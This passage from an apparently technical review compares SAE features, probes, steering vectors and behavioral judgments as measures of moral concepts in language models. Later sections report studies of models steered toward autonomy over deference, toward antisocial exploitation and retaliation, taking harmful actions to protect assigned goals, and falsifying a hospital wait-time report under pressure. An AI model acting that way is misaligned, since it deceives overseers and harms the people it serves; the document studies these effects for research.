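Choosing features by their descriptions is the safest rule for comparing them with probes, but the descriptions can be inaccurate. The best evidence comes from *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built from the descriptions of Gemma Scope features. For each of 500 concepts at each of four model layers, a language model wrote texts that contained the concept. The test texts also included harder negatives, which used related words in another sense. Each method had to detect the concept and, in a separate steering test, make the model write about it. The detection scores below are average AUROCs, and the steering scores run from 0 to 2.

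| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts, without the model's hidden states | 0.914 | — |
| SAE feature chosen by description | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The features did far worse than simple methods trained on 144 labeled examples, even though the concepts came from the features' own descriptions, which might have favored them. Using those examples to choose each feature closed about 90 percent of the gap to the linear probe, which suggests that bad descriptions were a larger problem than bad features. Wu and colleagues note that automatic descriptions tend to focus on particular tokens and miss more abstract ideas. For the smaller of the two models, they had to use SAEs trained on a version without instruction training, which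 may have lowered the scores.

The word-count result makes the high detection scores less impressive, because vocabulary alone was almost enough for detection. Features chosen with labels were also slightly worse for steering than features chosen by description.

Researchers must therefore choose between accurate features that depend on the probe's labels and more independent features that may be too inaccurate to agree with other measures. A reasonable compromise is to use a separate set of texts to choose the features, as for probes and reading vectors. Repeating the selection with shuffled labels would show how much agreement the search produces by chance, but not how much comes from a shared nuisance variable.

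### Traits split across several features

A single feature may cover only part of a trait. A dictionary could have one feature for comforting children, another for nursing and a third for cruelty to animals, but none for care in general. Suppose half of the test sentences involve care, and ten features each detect a different tenth of those sentences perfectly. Each feature is active on 5 percent of the test set and correlates with care at only √(0.05/0.95) = 0.23, while the sum of all ten correlates with care at 1. A researcher who used only the best single feature would see poor same-trait agreement and might wrongly conclude that the probe and the SAE disagree.

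This kind of splitting seems common even for simple concepts. Mueller and colleagues trained probes that could use only a limited number of features. For most kinds of SAE, accuracy leveled off at about ten features, but for one kind it was still rising at 50.

The most direct remedy is to choose a fixed number of features per trait, put their activations on a common scale and add them with equal weights, reversing the sign of any feature that is more active when the trait is absent. Because each token has its own activations, the researcher also has to take each feature's average or maximum over the sentence, using the same choice for every trait. Learned weights might work better, but they turn the score into another probe. Features shared by two traits can also make their scores correlate. If the care and fairness scores each add up ten unrelated features of equal variance and have three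 features in common, they correlate at 0.30 because of the overlap alone.

In Llama-3.1-8B, Zhao and colleagues kept the 1,000 to 10,000 features, out of 131,072, with the largest activation gaps. They rebuilt the hidden states from those features, added back the original reconstruction error, and computed a new difference of means. At the best of four settings, steering with it beat the ordinary difference of means by 4 to 10 percentage points on five of six concepts, including sycophancy and corrigibility. With 50 test prompts per concept, this gain amounts to two to five prompts, and choosing the best setting exaggerates it. In a multitrait-multimethod matrix, the result is better described as a filtered reading vector than as a separate SAE method.

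### Dictionaries trained with other seeds or sizes

Training an SAE again can produce different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed for their initial weights. They counted a feature as shared if a single feature in the other SAE matched both its encoder weights and its decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42 percent of features were shared in SAEs with about 32,000 features trained on Pythia 160M, a small model, and 30 percent in SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B. Across nine SAEs trained on Pythia 160M, about 35 percent of the features in any one SAE had no match in the other eight.

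A feature can have a good description and still not reappear in another SAE. One feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, scoring 0.865 out of 1. Its closest match in another SAE had an alignment of only 0.10 and responded to something else.

Gerasimov and colleagues got more encouraging results when they trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2. On average, a feature had about a 75 percent chance of reappearing in another run. The features that almost never reappeared were mostly rare and tied to spelling or punctuation, and removing them barely affected the model's predictions. Together, these unstable features occupied much the same region of the hidden-state space from run to run, even though their individual directions changed. Features for moral concepts may reappear more reliably, since they are presumably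 more like the phrase-level and semantic features that tended to reappear. But GPT-2 is small, and Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries.

An invented example shows why a sum of features may be more reliable than the individual features. Half of a test set is neutral, and the other half is split equally among sentences about cruelty to children, cruelty to adults, neglect of children and neglect of adults. One dictionary has a feature for cruelty and one for neglect, while another has a feature for harm to children and one for harm to adults. The cruelty feature correlates with the feature for harm to children at only 0.33. But adding the two features in each dictionary gives identical results, because each sum detects all four kinds of harm.

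Dictionary size can also change what a feature covers, since a broad feature in a small dictionary may become several narrow ones in a larger one. Paulo and Belrose also describe cases in which a specific feature, such as one for the token "lion", may prevent a more general one, such as "starts with the letter L", from being active. Similarly, a care feature could be inactive on a sentence about a nurse because a nursing feature is active instead.

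To measure the reliability of SAE scores, researchers should train several SAEs, repeat the whole selection procedure on each, and correlate the final scores. Comparing SAEs from a public collection may not be an adequate substitute, because they may share a random seed. Gemma Scope's developers told Paulo and Belrose that they had used the same seed for every SAE in their collection.

### Do features keep known concepts apart?

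In *MAXBENCH*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) introduced a newer benchmark that covers broader concepts: animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years. They chose SAE features by correlation with labels and combined up to 16 decoder directions. They then drew random points from the space those directions span, moved the model's hidden states toward each point, and had another model rate the output. The overall score, from 0 to 2, combines how clearly the output expresses the concept, how varied its examples are, how fluent it is and how well it follows the instruction.

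| Model | SAE features | Single difference of means | Linear probe, several directions | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.99 | 1.04 | 1.54 | 0.98 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1.25 | 1.14 | 1.35 | 1.75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.12 | 1.10 | 1.17 | 1.71 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.89 | 0.74 | 1.24 | 1.61 |

The probes did better than the SAE features in all four models, but the comparison is uneven because the probes' points were centered on the concept's average hidden state and the SAE points were centered on zero. In Gemma-3-1B, random points around that average scored 1.39 without any learned directions, so some of the probes' advantage there probably came from the center. In the other three models, random points scored only 0.31 to 0.63. The benchmark also tests one concept at a time, so it does not measure whether a feature for one concept also responds to another.

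Mueller and colleagues used a grammar to generate sentences whose voice, tense, sentiment and subject area were known. "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings", for instance, is active, present, positive and about science. This gave them the trusted labels that moral concepts lack. They trained SAEs and probes on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, sometimes making two properties occur together in the training sentences. They then tested the SAEs and probes on sentences in which the properties were independent.

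When the properties were also independent in training, each probe identified its own property almost perfectly and did no better than chance on the others. The probes' results began to deteriorate once the correlation between properties in training passed 0.5, a level that the correlation between harm and distress could easily exceed in ordinary writing. Until the training correlation reached about 0.9, the best single SAE feature for a property usually tracked it much less closely than the probe did. Most features were related to only one property, though. This suggests that SAE features can distinguish between concepts quite well, and that their main weakness is that each captures only part of a concept.

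The separation largely disappeared when Mueller and colleagues used the features for steering. They set the best feature for each property to five times its maximum activation, then divided the effect on that property by the total effect on the others. The average ratio ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across models and types of SAE. The total covers seven to nine other properties, such as past tense or negative sentiment, so at a ratio of 0.25 the average unintended effect was about half as large as the intended one.

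Steering with two features at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so each feature was changing several properties by itself, not through interactions with the other. Similarly, a care feature and a fairness feature could have nearly unrelated activations across a set of sentences, even though increasing either one could change the model's answers about both care and fairness.

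## Steering vectors as a measurement

Probes, reading vectors and SAE features score a text from its hidden states. A steering experiment changes the hidden states and measures the effect on the model's output, so it can show whether the model's answers depend on a direction, which scores alone cannot. But it usually produces an average effect, such as a lower rating, while the correlations in the matrix need a score for each sentence.

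### Adding and removing a direction

To add a direction *w* of length one, researchers replace each hidden state *h* with *h* + α*w*, where α is the strength. To remove it, they subtract the part of the hidden state that lies along it:

*h* − (*w* · *h*)*w*

With the direction (0.6, 0.8), a text whose hidden state is (3, 1) scores 2.6. Adding the direction with a strength of 2 gives (4.2, 2.6), which scores 4.6. Removing it gives (1.44, −1.08), which scores 0.

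A score of 0 isn't necessarily neutral. If neutral sentences score about 5 and sentences about cruelty score about 7, removal sets both to 0, far outside their usual range, so setting every score to 5 would be safer. Removal can also have too little effect. In *Value Entanglement* (2026), removing a "morality vector" did not give reliable results in validation tests, so the researchers subtracted it twice, which would turn a score of 2.6 into −2.6. This is closer to adding the opposite of the concept than to deleting it.

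A push of the same strength can affect different models very differently. Sadeghi and Becker therefore scaled each push to the length of the hidden state and measured its side effect on 200 unrelated Wikipedia sentences. The side effect was the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the model's next-word predictions with and without the push. For a push one-tenth as long as the hidden state, the side effect was small in two models but about 100 times larger in Gemma-3-12B. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions at strengths that produced the same side effect, so that no direction could look better just by disturbing the model more. This control is imperfect because a push that barely affects predictions on Wikipedia text may still disrupt answers to moral questions.

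For some traits, no steering strength works well. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) reports that many stylistic traits, such as rhyme, could not be steered reliably without making the output incoherent. If an incoherent answer still receives a moral rating, the rating will look like a steering effect.

### An effect for each sentence

Researchers can add steering to the matrix by having the model rate every test sentence twice, once normally and once with a trait's direction removed, and using the difference as the sentence's score. Suppose a model rates "He mocked a crying child" 6.5 for unkindness normally and 4.0 without the care direction, but its rating of "He jumped the queue" falls only from 3.0 to 2.8. The care scores are then 2.5 and 0.2. Repeating this for fairness and sanctity, each with its own direction and rating question, gives each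 sentence three scores, which researchers can correlate with scores from other methods.

These scores are less independent than they look. For small changes, the rating shifts by *g* · δ when the hidden state shifts by δ, where *g* lists how sensitive the rating is to each number in the hidden state. Removal shifts the hidden state by −(*w* · *h*)*w*, so

change in rating = −(*w* · *h*)(*g* · *w*)

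The term *w* · *h* is the score that a probe with direction *w* would give. If *g* · *w* is about the same for every sentence, the correlation between the probe's scores and the removal effects will be close to 1 or −1, whatever the direction stands for. The removal effects then add only the information that *g* · *w* isn't zero. Adding the direction would be even less useful, because every sentence's rating would then change by about the same amount. Removal effects also share part of their method with behavioral judgments, because they depend on the model's ordinary ratings.

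Effects on single items can also be very noisy. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, gave models multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a Stanford professor's supposed answer, and steered them toward mentioning the hint in their reasoning. On one set of difficult science questions, steering made Gemma-3 12B start mentioning the hint in 22 percent of cases and stop mentioning it in 16 percent, so 38 percent of responses changed but the average effect was only 6 percentage points. Researchers can reduce noise by averaging over several wordings of the rating question, and should repeat the whole procedure to measure reliability.

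Reversed effects are common with steering vectors, even those that work on average. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* investigates the cause using 36 sets of two-option questions about an assistant's behavior and personality. Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired training texts pointed in similar directions, and when the two groups of texts were well separated along the steering direction. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), by contrast, the distance between positive and negative examples did not predict steering success across 50 behaviors. These results may be compatible, because two groups whose averages are far apart can still overlap if each group is widely spread.

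### A table of effects

The alternative is to keep the averages and put them in a table, with the steered trait in rows and the measured trait in columns. In this invented example, researchers add each vector at a strength that has the same side effect on unrelated text, and record the average change in the model's ratings on a seven-point scale:

| Vector added | Care rating | Fairness rating | Sanctity rating |
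|---|---|---|---|
| Care | **0.9** | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Fairness | 0.7 | **0.6** | 0.1 |
| Sanctity | 0.3 | 0.2 | **0.5** |
| Random vectors, average | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The bold diagonal values show each vector's effect on its own trait. Each should be the largest value in its row and column. All three are the largest in their columns, but the fairness value is not the largest in its row, because the fairness vector raises care ratings by 0.7 and fairness ratings by only 0.6.

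One possible reason is that care ratings rise whenever something disturbs the model. Random vectors, shown in the last row, also raise them by 0.3. If this rise adds to each vector's specific effect, subtracting the random row leaves the fairness vector with an effect of 0.5 on fairness and 0.4 on care. All three vectors then have their largest effect on their own trait, though the margin is narrow for the fairness vector.

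Nguyen and colleagues built steering vectors from four kinds of hint and tested each vector on all four. Their results show how much a vector's effect can depend on the kind of hint it is tested on. A vector's effect on a new kind of hint correlated .87 with how well the vector built from that kind worked on it, but only .11 with how well the original vector worked on the kind it was built from. Part of the .87 correlation arose because both effects were measured on the same test questions. When they were measured on separate halves of the questions, which gives noisier estimates, the correlation was about .41.

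A valid steering vector can also produce a small value on the diagonal if the model already expresses the trait strongly. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) calls a trait "natural" if the model already expresses it at 70 or more out of 100 and steering adds no more than 10 points. A kindness vector would add little kindness to a model that is already kind, so researchers should also steer the model away from kindness.

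A single row of the table is not enough to judge discrimination between traits. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that a "nervous" vector raised nervousness by 83.8 points and carelessness by 15.4, and concludes that the steering was highly targeted. But if a "careless" vector raised nervousness more than carelessness, the table would not separate the two traits. Large tables also need correction for chance results. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) tests 67 behaviors, using about 128,000 generated texts per model. Its table has 4,422 off-diagonal entries, so about 221 would pass an uncorrected 5 percent significance test even if no vector had side effects. The researchers corrected for this and rebuilt the table from two separate sets of prompts to check that the side effects recurred.

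An effect table resembles the part of Campbell and Fiske's matrix that relates two different methods. Its diagonal corresponds to same-trait agreement and its other entries to the baseline, so comparing each diagonal entry with the others in its row and column is a version of their second criterion. The table can't be used to apply the strict criterion, which requires a measure of same-method overlap. Its entries are changes in ratings, so a 0.6 in the table is not directly comparable to a correlation of .60.

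### Steering with a probe's own direction

Adding a probe's direction to a model's hidden states tests whether the model uses that direction, which the probe's accuracy doesn't show. Researchers often also treat a resulting change in behavior as independent confirmation that the probe measures its concept. It isn't independent, because the steering direction comes from the same texts and labels as the probe, with the same confounds.

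The earlier direction *u* + 0.8*v* mixes the shift due to wrongness, *u*, with the shift due to distress, *v*. Adding it changes the model's wrongness rating in proportion to *g* · *u* + 0.8(*g* · *v*). If the model rates acts more harshly whenever a text seems distressing, steering will raise the rating even if *g* · *u* is zero. The probe and the steering experiment would then agree because distress affects both. Their agreement would be more informative if the steering vector were built from separately written texts, in which distress and wrongness vary independently.

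A probe's direction may also be a poor choice for steering. Sadeghi and Becker steered with directions ranging from the probe to the difference of means, keeping the side effect the same for each. For truthfulness, they measured how much steering increased the model's preference for a true answer over the best false one. For sentiment, they measured the shift toward positive words after "Overall, the experience was". Across three models, ten layers and two concepts, the best probe was the best steering direction in only one of the 60 combinations. Directions closer to the difference of means tended to steer better.

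The exception was an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B, where the difference of means did not make answers more truthful. In four other combinations, the nearly best directions for the two tasks overlapped, so the contrast was weaker. At each model's main layer, the best truthfulness probe had only 21 to 64 percent of the steering effect of the difference of means. The sentiment results depended heavily on the texts. When λ, the constant that controls the correction for spread, equaled the average variance within groups, the direction had 76 to 100 percent of the effect of the difference of means. This fell to 22 to 54 percent when the probe and the steering used the same texts.

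Geometry explains much of the weakness. Directions near the probe end have low cosines with the difference of means (0.25 to 0.46), so most of each push was in other directions. The limit on side effects allowed these pushes to be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong as a push along the difference of means. If behavior responds only to the part of the push along the difference of means, the expected effect is about one-third to two-thirds as large, which roughly matches the results in several cases.

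Sadeghi and Becker did not test moral concepts, but the same distinction between detecting and steering probably applies to them. If a probe for care fails to steer the model, that is weak evidence that the model does not use the concept of care, because a difference-of-means vector from the same texts might still steer the model.

### Different vectors with similar effects

Successful steering doesn't identify a unique direction. Suppose a rating depends only on the first of two numbers in a hidden state. Adding (1, 5) then raises the rating by the same amount as adding (1, −5), even though the two vectors point in nearly opposite directions (cosine −0.92).

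Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, generalize this argument. For small pushes, adding *v* changes the model's output scores by *Jv*, where *J* is a matrix of the output's sensitivity to each number in the hidden state. If another vector *v*₀ has no effect, so that *Jv*₀ = 0, then

*J*(*v* + *v*₀) = *Jv*

Adding any multiple of *v*₀ to a steering vector doesn't change the result, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect. This is only approximately true for stronger steering, and it requires *v*₀ to have no effect on any prompt.

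The problem is worse when researchers record only a few ratings instead of the full output. With 300 sentences and three ratings each, a steering experiment yields 900 effects. For small pushes, each effect places one linear constraint on the vector. A vector with 2,048 numbers could therefore vary in at least 1,148 independent ways without changing any of the effects.

Venkatesh and Kurapath compared steering vectors for five traits, including politeness and truthfulness, in two models. For each trait they built one vector from the difference of means and another from a principal component. The cosines between the two ranged from −.54 to +.32. Yet the texts produced with the two vectors differed by at most 0.25 standard deviations on automatic measures of the trait. In eight of ten comparisons the difference was below 0.2, which they treat as negligible. Two vectors that both had very little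 effect would also produce similar texts, so this comparison is convincing only where each vector has a clear effect.

A further test suggests that "equivalent" is too strong a word for the overall behavior. When Venkatesh and Kurapath added a perpendicular vector of equal length to a steering vector, the model's next-word scores shifted 54 to 105 percent as much as they had under the original steering, even though similar additions had barely changed the measured traits. Measuring more traits would probably reveal differences between some of these vectors.

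Nguyen and colleagues found a similar pattern using a different approach. They built some vectors from differences of means and others by optimization, which adjusts a vector step by step to make a chosen response more likely. The optimized vectors were almost perpendicular to the mean-difference ones, with cosines between −.04 and .04. On a general-knowledge test, vectors from all four construction methods made Gemma-3 12B mention the hint 24 to 28 percentage points more often. However, this is only indirect evidence that perpendicular vectors can have similarly large effects, because the cosines come from vectors built on the science questions, where the mean-difference vector's effect was only about 6 points.

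Researchers cannot infer the model's direction for a concept from a change in behavior. If adding a vector makes the model condemn cruelty more strongly, something in the vector affects such judgments, but many other vectors might have the same effect. Two vectors with similar effects may therefore point in different directions, and a low cosine between a care probe and a care steering vector doesn't show that they concern different concepts. A table can more safely support claims about effects, such as the claim that a particular vector changes care ratings more than fairness ratings.

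### Five agentic traits on one axis

The clearest example of an effect table that fails to separate its traits comes from Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*. Yap built vectors for five traits of AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as web search. Each vector came from a probe trained on SAE activations, which Yap converted into a direction in the hidden states. The model then worked through 50 scenarios with and without each vector. The table gives the change in each measure, in standard deviations:

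| Vector added | Autonomy | Deference | Tool use | Persistence | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | **0.94** | −0.94 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| Deference | 0.52 | **−0.52** | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.65 |
| Tool use | 0.68 | −0.68 | **0.62** | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| Persistence | 1.29 | −1.29 | 0.25 | **−0.52** | 0.47 |
| Risk | 1.29 | −1.29 | 0.26 | −0.49 | **0.40** |

None of the five vectors had its largest effect on its own trait. The persistence and deference vectors each lowered the trait they were named for. Yap concludes that all five mainly shift the model along one axis, from asking the user to acting alone.

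The measures exaggerate this result. Autonomy means never asking the user and deference means asking at least once, so their columns are mirror images. Without the deference column, the autonomy and tool-use vectors come close to passing along their rows, but the persistence and risk vectors still fail by a wide margin. Their shared value of 1.29 is probably a ceiling, reached if the unsteered model asks the user in 23 of the 50 scenarios and the steered model never does. A model that has stopped using tools also never asks, so it counts as fully autonomous. Yap found that both vectors mostly suppressed activity without replacing it, so inactivity probably explains part of the effect.

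Yap replies that the tool-use and risk measures come from separate counts and show the same shift toward action. Both do rise in every row, but all five measures come from the same records of tool calls, and breaking those records down by type of call shows differences between the vectors. With the autonomy vector, 48 percent of the model's tool calls ran code, while with the tool-use vector at a higher strength, 88 percent were web searches. Human ratings of the transcripts would help show whether the traits are inseparable or the measures are too crude to separate them.

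The vectors were nearly perpendicular, with cosines no higher than 0.086. Most came from different layers, which makes the cosines hard to interpret, but the risk and tool-use vectors came from the same layer and had a cosine of −0.065. A moral study could likewise find perpendicular vectors for care and fairness that have the same effect on the model's judgments.

The risk and tool-use probes were about equally accurate, explaining 79.5 and 79.2 percent of the variance in their labels. Adding the tool-use vector increased the number of actions the model took on its own, but adding the risk vector did not, at any strength. Yap calls the risk direction "causally inert", but it did change behavior, mainly by making the model do less, without producing the trait that its probe predicted.

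### Exploitation without deception

*Exploitation Without Deception* (Berg and Lulla, 2026), a study of antisocial traits, found more separation. Berg and Lulla steered Llama-3.3-70B with SAE features related to the "Dark Triad" of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. They had the model respond to 140 questionnaire items as a manipulative person and as a kind one, then selected three features that differed most between the two sets of responses. The features' labels were "manipulation and control", "disregard for societal expectations" and "acting without consequences".

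Amplifying all three features raised the model's average score across 12 workplace and everyday scenarios from 1.38 to 2.15 on a five-point scale of antisocial choices. The model became more willing to exploit colleagues, claim credit and retaliate. Scores on the two scenarios about deception stayed at 1, the minimum. On an empathy questionnaire, callousness rose from 1.77 to 3.73, while the ability to recognize emotions fell only from 3.92 to 3.50.

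The features also had different effects when amplified one at a time. "Manipulation and control" increased exploitation but not aggression or callousness, while "acting without consequences" increased aggression and callousness. "Disregard for societal expectations" mainly strengthened the model's support for harmful choices it had already endorsed.

The choice of features also mattered. Three features that Berg and Lulla found by searching for words such as "narcissistic" raised the model's self-reported Dark Triad score from 2.56 to 2.96, but did not make its choices in the scenarios more antisocial. A table with only self-reports would have made these features look effective.

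The separation between exploitation and deception is suggestive, but it depends on very few items. A separate deception game gave the same results in every condition, even when a prompt told the model to be deeply Machiavellian, so the game may have been insensitive. The two deception scenarios are better evidence, because steering did not change their scores even though the Machiavellian prompt showed that they could change. That prompt raised the average over all 12 scenarios to 4.83, which is possible only if the deception pair averaged at least 4.

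The results on moral dilemmas are harder to interpret. Before steering, the model endorsed harm in 20 percent of dilemmas where the harm brought little benefit. Amplifying the features raised this to 48 percent, but suppressing them also raised it, to 40 percent. If the features controlled willingness to harm, suppressing them should have lowered the endorsement rate or left it unchanged. The two increases average 24 points, while half the difference between them is only 4, so most of the change may reflect a general disturbance of the model.

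Berg and Lulla used one model and five runs per condition. Because their three features do not correspond one-to-one to the three Dark Triad traits, their results don't form an effect table with a diagonal. They also had no feature that increased deception. If such a feature raised deception without raising exploitation, that would be much stronger evidence that the model separates the two.

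## The model's own moral judgments

Steering experiments measure their effects through a model's answers, which can also serve as a separate method, behavioral judgment. Of the five methods, it has the least in common with a linear probe, and it works on closed models. But the model's answer depends on the form of the question as well as on the act being judged.

### Answer formats and their biases

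Suppose the test sentence is "He kept the money his friend had lent him." Researchers could obtain a judgment in several ways:

| Format | Example | What the format can add to the score |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | "How wrong was this, from 0 to 10?" | A preference for certain numbers or one end of the scale |
| Yes or no | "Was this wrong?" | A pull toward one word, or toward the option listed first or last |
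| Labeled choice | "A: It was wrong. B: It was acceptable." | A pull toward a letter, a position or the term that the question names |
| Answer-word probabilities | The chance that "This was morally" continues with "wrong" | Dependence on the chosen words and on how often the model would use any of them |
| Free text | "Give your verdict in one sentence." | Errors by whoever classifies the reply, and few intermediate scores |
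| Questionnaire | "I tend to repay my debts." | Flattering self-description |
| Conduct | The model plays a clerk who can return or keep a deposit | Effects of incentives, instructions and ability |

A questionnaire describes the model, so researchers have to rewrite it to score individual sentences. The other formats can all score sentences, but each can distort the result.

Yes-or-no questions show how large the distortion can be. Let *p*₊ be the chance that a model supports an act when "yes" means support, and *p*₋ the chance when "no" means support. Suppose a model answers "yes" 30 percent of the time to "Do you approve?" and 20 percent of the time to "Do you oppose?". Then *p*₊ = .30 and *p*₋ = .80, and

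stance = *p*₊ + *p*₋ − 1 = .10

pull toward "yes" = *p*₊ − *p*₋ = −.50

The model leans slightly toward support, but the first question alone would have suggested opposition.

In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) used this calculation to test ten recent models on 20 moral dilemmas. Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a pull of −0.91, close to the minimum of −1. Of this, −0.70 came from the word "no" and −0.21 from its position as the second option. GPT-5.6-Luna had a pull of only −0.08 with yes-or-no answers, but when neutral letters replaced "yes" and "no", it had a pull of 0.42 toward affirming whatever the question proposed. An opposite pull toward the word "no" could have hidden this in the yes-or-no answers.

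These biases differ from the tendency to agree familiar from human surveys. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for that tendency in an earlier generation of models and found a bias toward answering "no", whether "no" meant agreeing or disagreeing.

Huang found that the pull was largest on dilemmas where the model was almost evenly split between the options and disappeared where it strongly favored one. If a sentence is borderline for both care and fairness, the pull could therefore push both scores the same way, which would raise same-method overlap. A pull that added the same amount to every score would not have this effect, because it would leave all correlations unchanged.

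Forced choices also hide indecision. When *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" to questions about their stated preferences, the models chose one of these answers in 48 to 100 percent of cases. Refusals cause a related problem, because dropping the sentences a model refuses to judge leaves each method with a different set of sentences.

Reading probabilities avoids the randomness of sampled answers, but it requires choosing a scale. A rise in the probability of "acceptable" from .01 to .02 is a tiny difference, but it raises the logarithm by 0.69, as much as a rise from .40 to .80 does. *Rule vs. Consequence* uses logarithms because "acceptable" had a probability below .10 on 59 percent of its items. The answer words may also have a low combined probability. In one small model tested by Liga and colleagues, only 2 to 16 percent of the probability fell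 on evaluative words when the prompt contained neither the word "morally" nor worked examples. Adding examples raised this to 31 to 63 percent.

Despite these problems, well-balanced formats agree closely. Huang had each model rate the dilemmas under 24 versions of a rating question, varying the scale, its direction and the wording. The reliability of a single version ranged from .79 to .97. In a separate test, the models stated a decision in free text and another model classified it. The resulting scores had a median correlation of .87 with the ratings.

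Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, found similar agreement across eight models, six languages and up to 105 short stories, most from the Moral Foundations Vignettes. Scores from free sentences and labeled choices had a median correlation of .92. The exception was negative questions such as "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?", where an opening "yes" can mean either answer. For these questions, scores from the opening word correlated only .67 with scores from the full sentence.

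Some of this agreement comes from mixing plainly acceptable acts with plain violations. With labeled choices, a model's scores in two languages correlated .88 on average across all stories, but only .43 among the violations. Free sentences gave less graded scores, with 81 percent at one end of the scale, compared with 49 percent for labeled choices. The choice of sentences and format can therefore change the correlations in a matrix even if the model's judgments stay the same.

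### Nudges and irrelevant emotion

Hints about the expected answer can also change a judgment. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, gave nine models two-option factual questions from two standard benchmarks and two-option moral questions from ETHICS. They then added a claim that experts or most people favored one option. The experiment produced 972,000 responses.

Strong nudges toward the right answer led the models to correct 40.2 percent of their wrong factual answers, and strong nudges toward a wrong answer led them to abandon 31.8 percent of their right ones. For moral questions the rates were almost equal, at 36.8 and 37.1 percent. The average ratio of the two rates across models was 1.58 for factual questions and 1.04 for moral ones. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models follow moral nudges regardless of their direction.

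The equal rates have a simpler explanation. Before any nudge, the models matched the ETHICS labels only 50.3 percent of the time, which is chance level. The nudge always contradicts the model's first answer, and the label only determines whether researchers call the nudge helpful or misleading. If the labels are unrelated to the answers, they split the questions roughly at random, so the two rates should be similar. Chance accuracy is also surprising on a dataset whose creators removed disputed cases, and could mean there was an error in converting the items to two-option questions.

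Misleading nudges changed 10 percent of Llama-3.1-70B's moral answers that had matched the labels, and 68 percent of GPT-4o-mini's. Even answers that models had given with over 90 percent probability changed 41 percent of the time. These are older models, but a rating prompt should still avoid suggesting an answer.

Irrelevant emotion has a similar effect. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* found that adding emotion reversed up to 20 percent of verdicts on a set of 1,008 claims about what people deserve. The claims come in groups of four. In one group, the speaker expects a boyfriend to pay for dinner because it is an anniversary (reasonable) or because the speaker cheated on him (unreasonable). Although every claim in a group received the same emotion, the models sometimes rated the unreasonable claims higher than the reasonable ones.

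Unless the reversals were noise, the effect of emotion must have differed between sentences, because a uniform shift in ratings could not have reversed the order. Such variation does affect correlations, but the experiment may exaggerate it because the rating prompt showed the model all versions of a situation and drew attention to the emotion.

### Judging, acting and representing

A model can judge an act wrong and still do it. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) separates judgment from action by asking "Is it right to report?" and "Do you report?" about the same situation, though the second answer is only a stated intention. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) found that models took harmful actions more often when they acted through a tool than when they chose between stated options.

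*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared judgments with actions in 248 scenarios. In one, a hospital employee called Dana must report an average emergency-room wait of 38 minutes, but a figure below 30 would earn a bonus that pays for her job. When asked what Dana should do, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct consistently chose the honest figure. When told that it was Dana, the model entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs.

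OLMo-3 mostly took an action it had judged wrong in 19 percent of the scenarios, which were selected because the model's actions were mixed or contradicted its judgment. This share fell to 10 percent when the pressure was removed and rose to 58 percent when an instruction ordered the violation. The effect of pressure on this share was uncertain, since the interval for the paired difference ran from 0 to 19 percentage points. The effect was clearer in the probabilities, where pressure widened the gap between acting and judging by 5.4 points (interval 2.1 to 8.6).

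Part of the remaining gap is probably due to the format, because the model reasoned before judging but not before acting. The judgments were also unstable, since rewording a scenario changed the chosen option 30 percent of the time.

Only two of the five models showed the gap. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did, but Tulu 3, which started from the same pretrained weights, did not. How well judgment predicts action therefore depends partly on later training, and a result from one model may not apply to another.

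Reblitz-Richardson cites earlier work suggesting that these models represent moral content broadly, but that their decisions to refuse requests use only a narrow part of it, concerned with harm. A probe could therefore detect unfairness correctly even if unfairness has no effect on what the model does.

Low agreement between a probe and the model's own judgments is ambiguous. The probe may measure something else, such as distress. Or the probe may be right, and the model may represent something its answers don't reflect, perhaps because it was trained to give neutral verdicts on disputed subjects. In the additive model, if the trait accounts for a share *t*₁ of the variance in the probe's scores and *t*₂ of the variance in the model's ratings, and the two have nothing else in common, their correlation is √(*t*₁*t*₂). A correlation of .20 could therefore come from a good probe and poor ratings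 (*t*₁ = .80, *t*₂ = .05) or the reverse.

Sentences on which the probe and the model's ratings disagree can help to separate these explanations. If the probe scores a peaceful deathbed scene as wrong and the model doesn't, the probe is probably at fault. If the probe detects unfairness in a mildly worded case of cheating that the model rates as neutral, but the model rates the same act as wrong when a different person does it, the neutral rating is more likely at fault. Researchers should decide in advance which results would count against the probe. Otherwise, they could excuse any failed probe by saying that the model represents more than it reports.

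### When self-reports predict behavior

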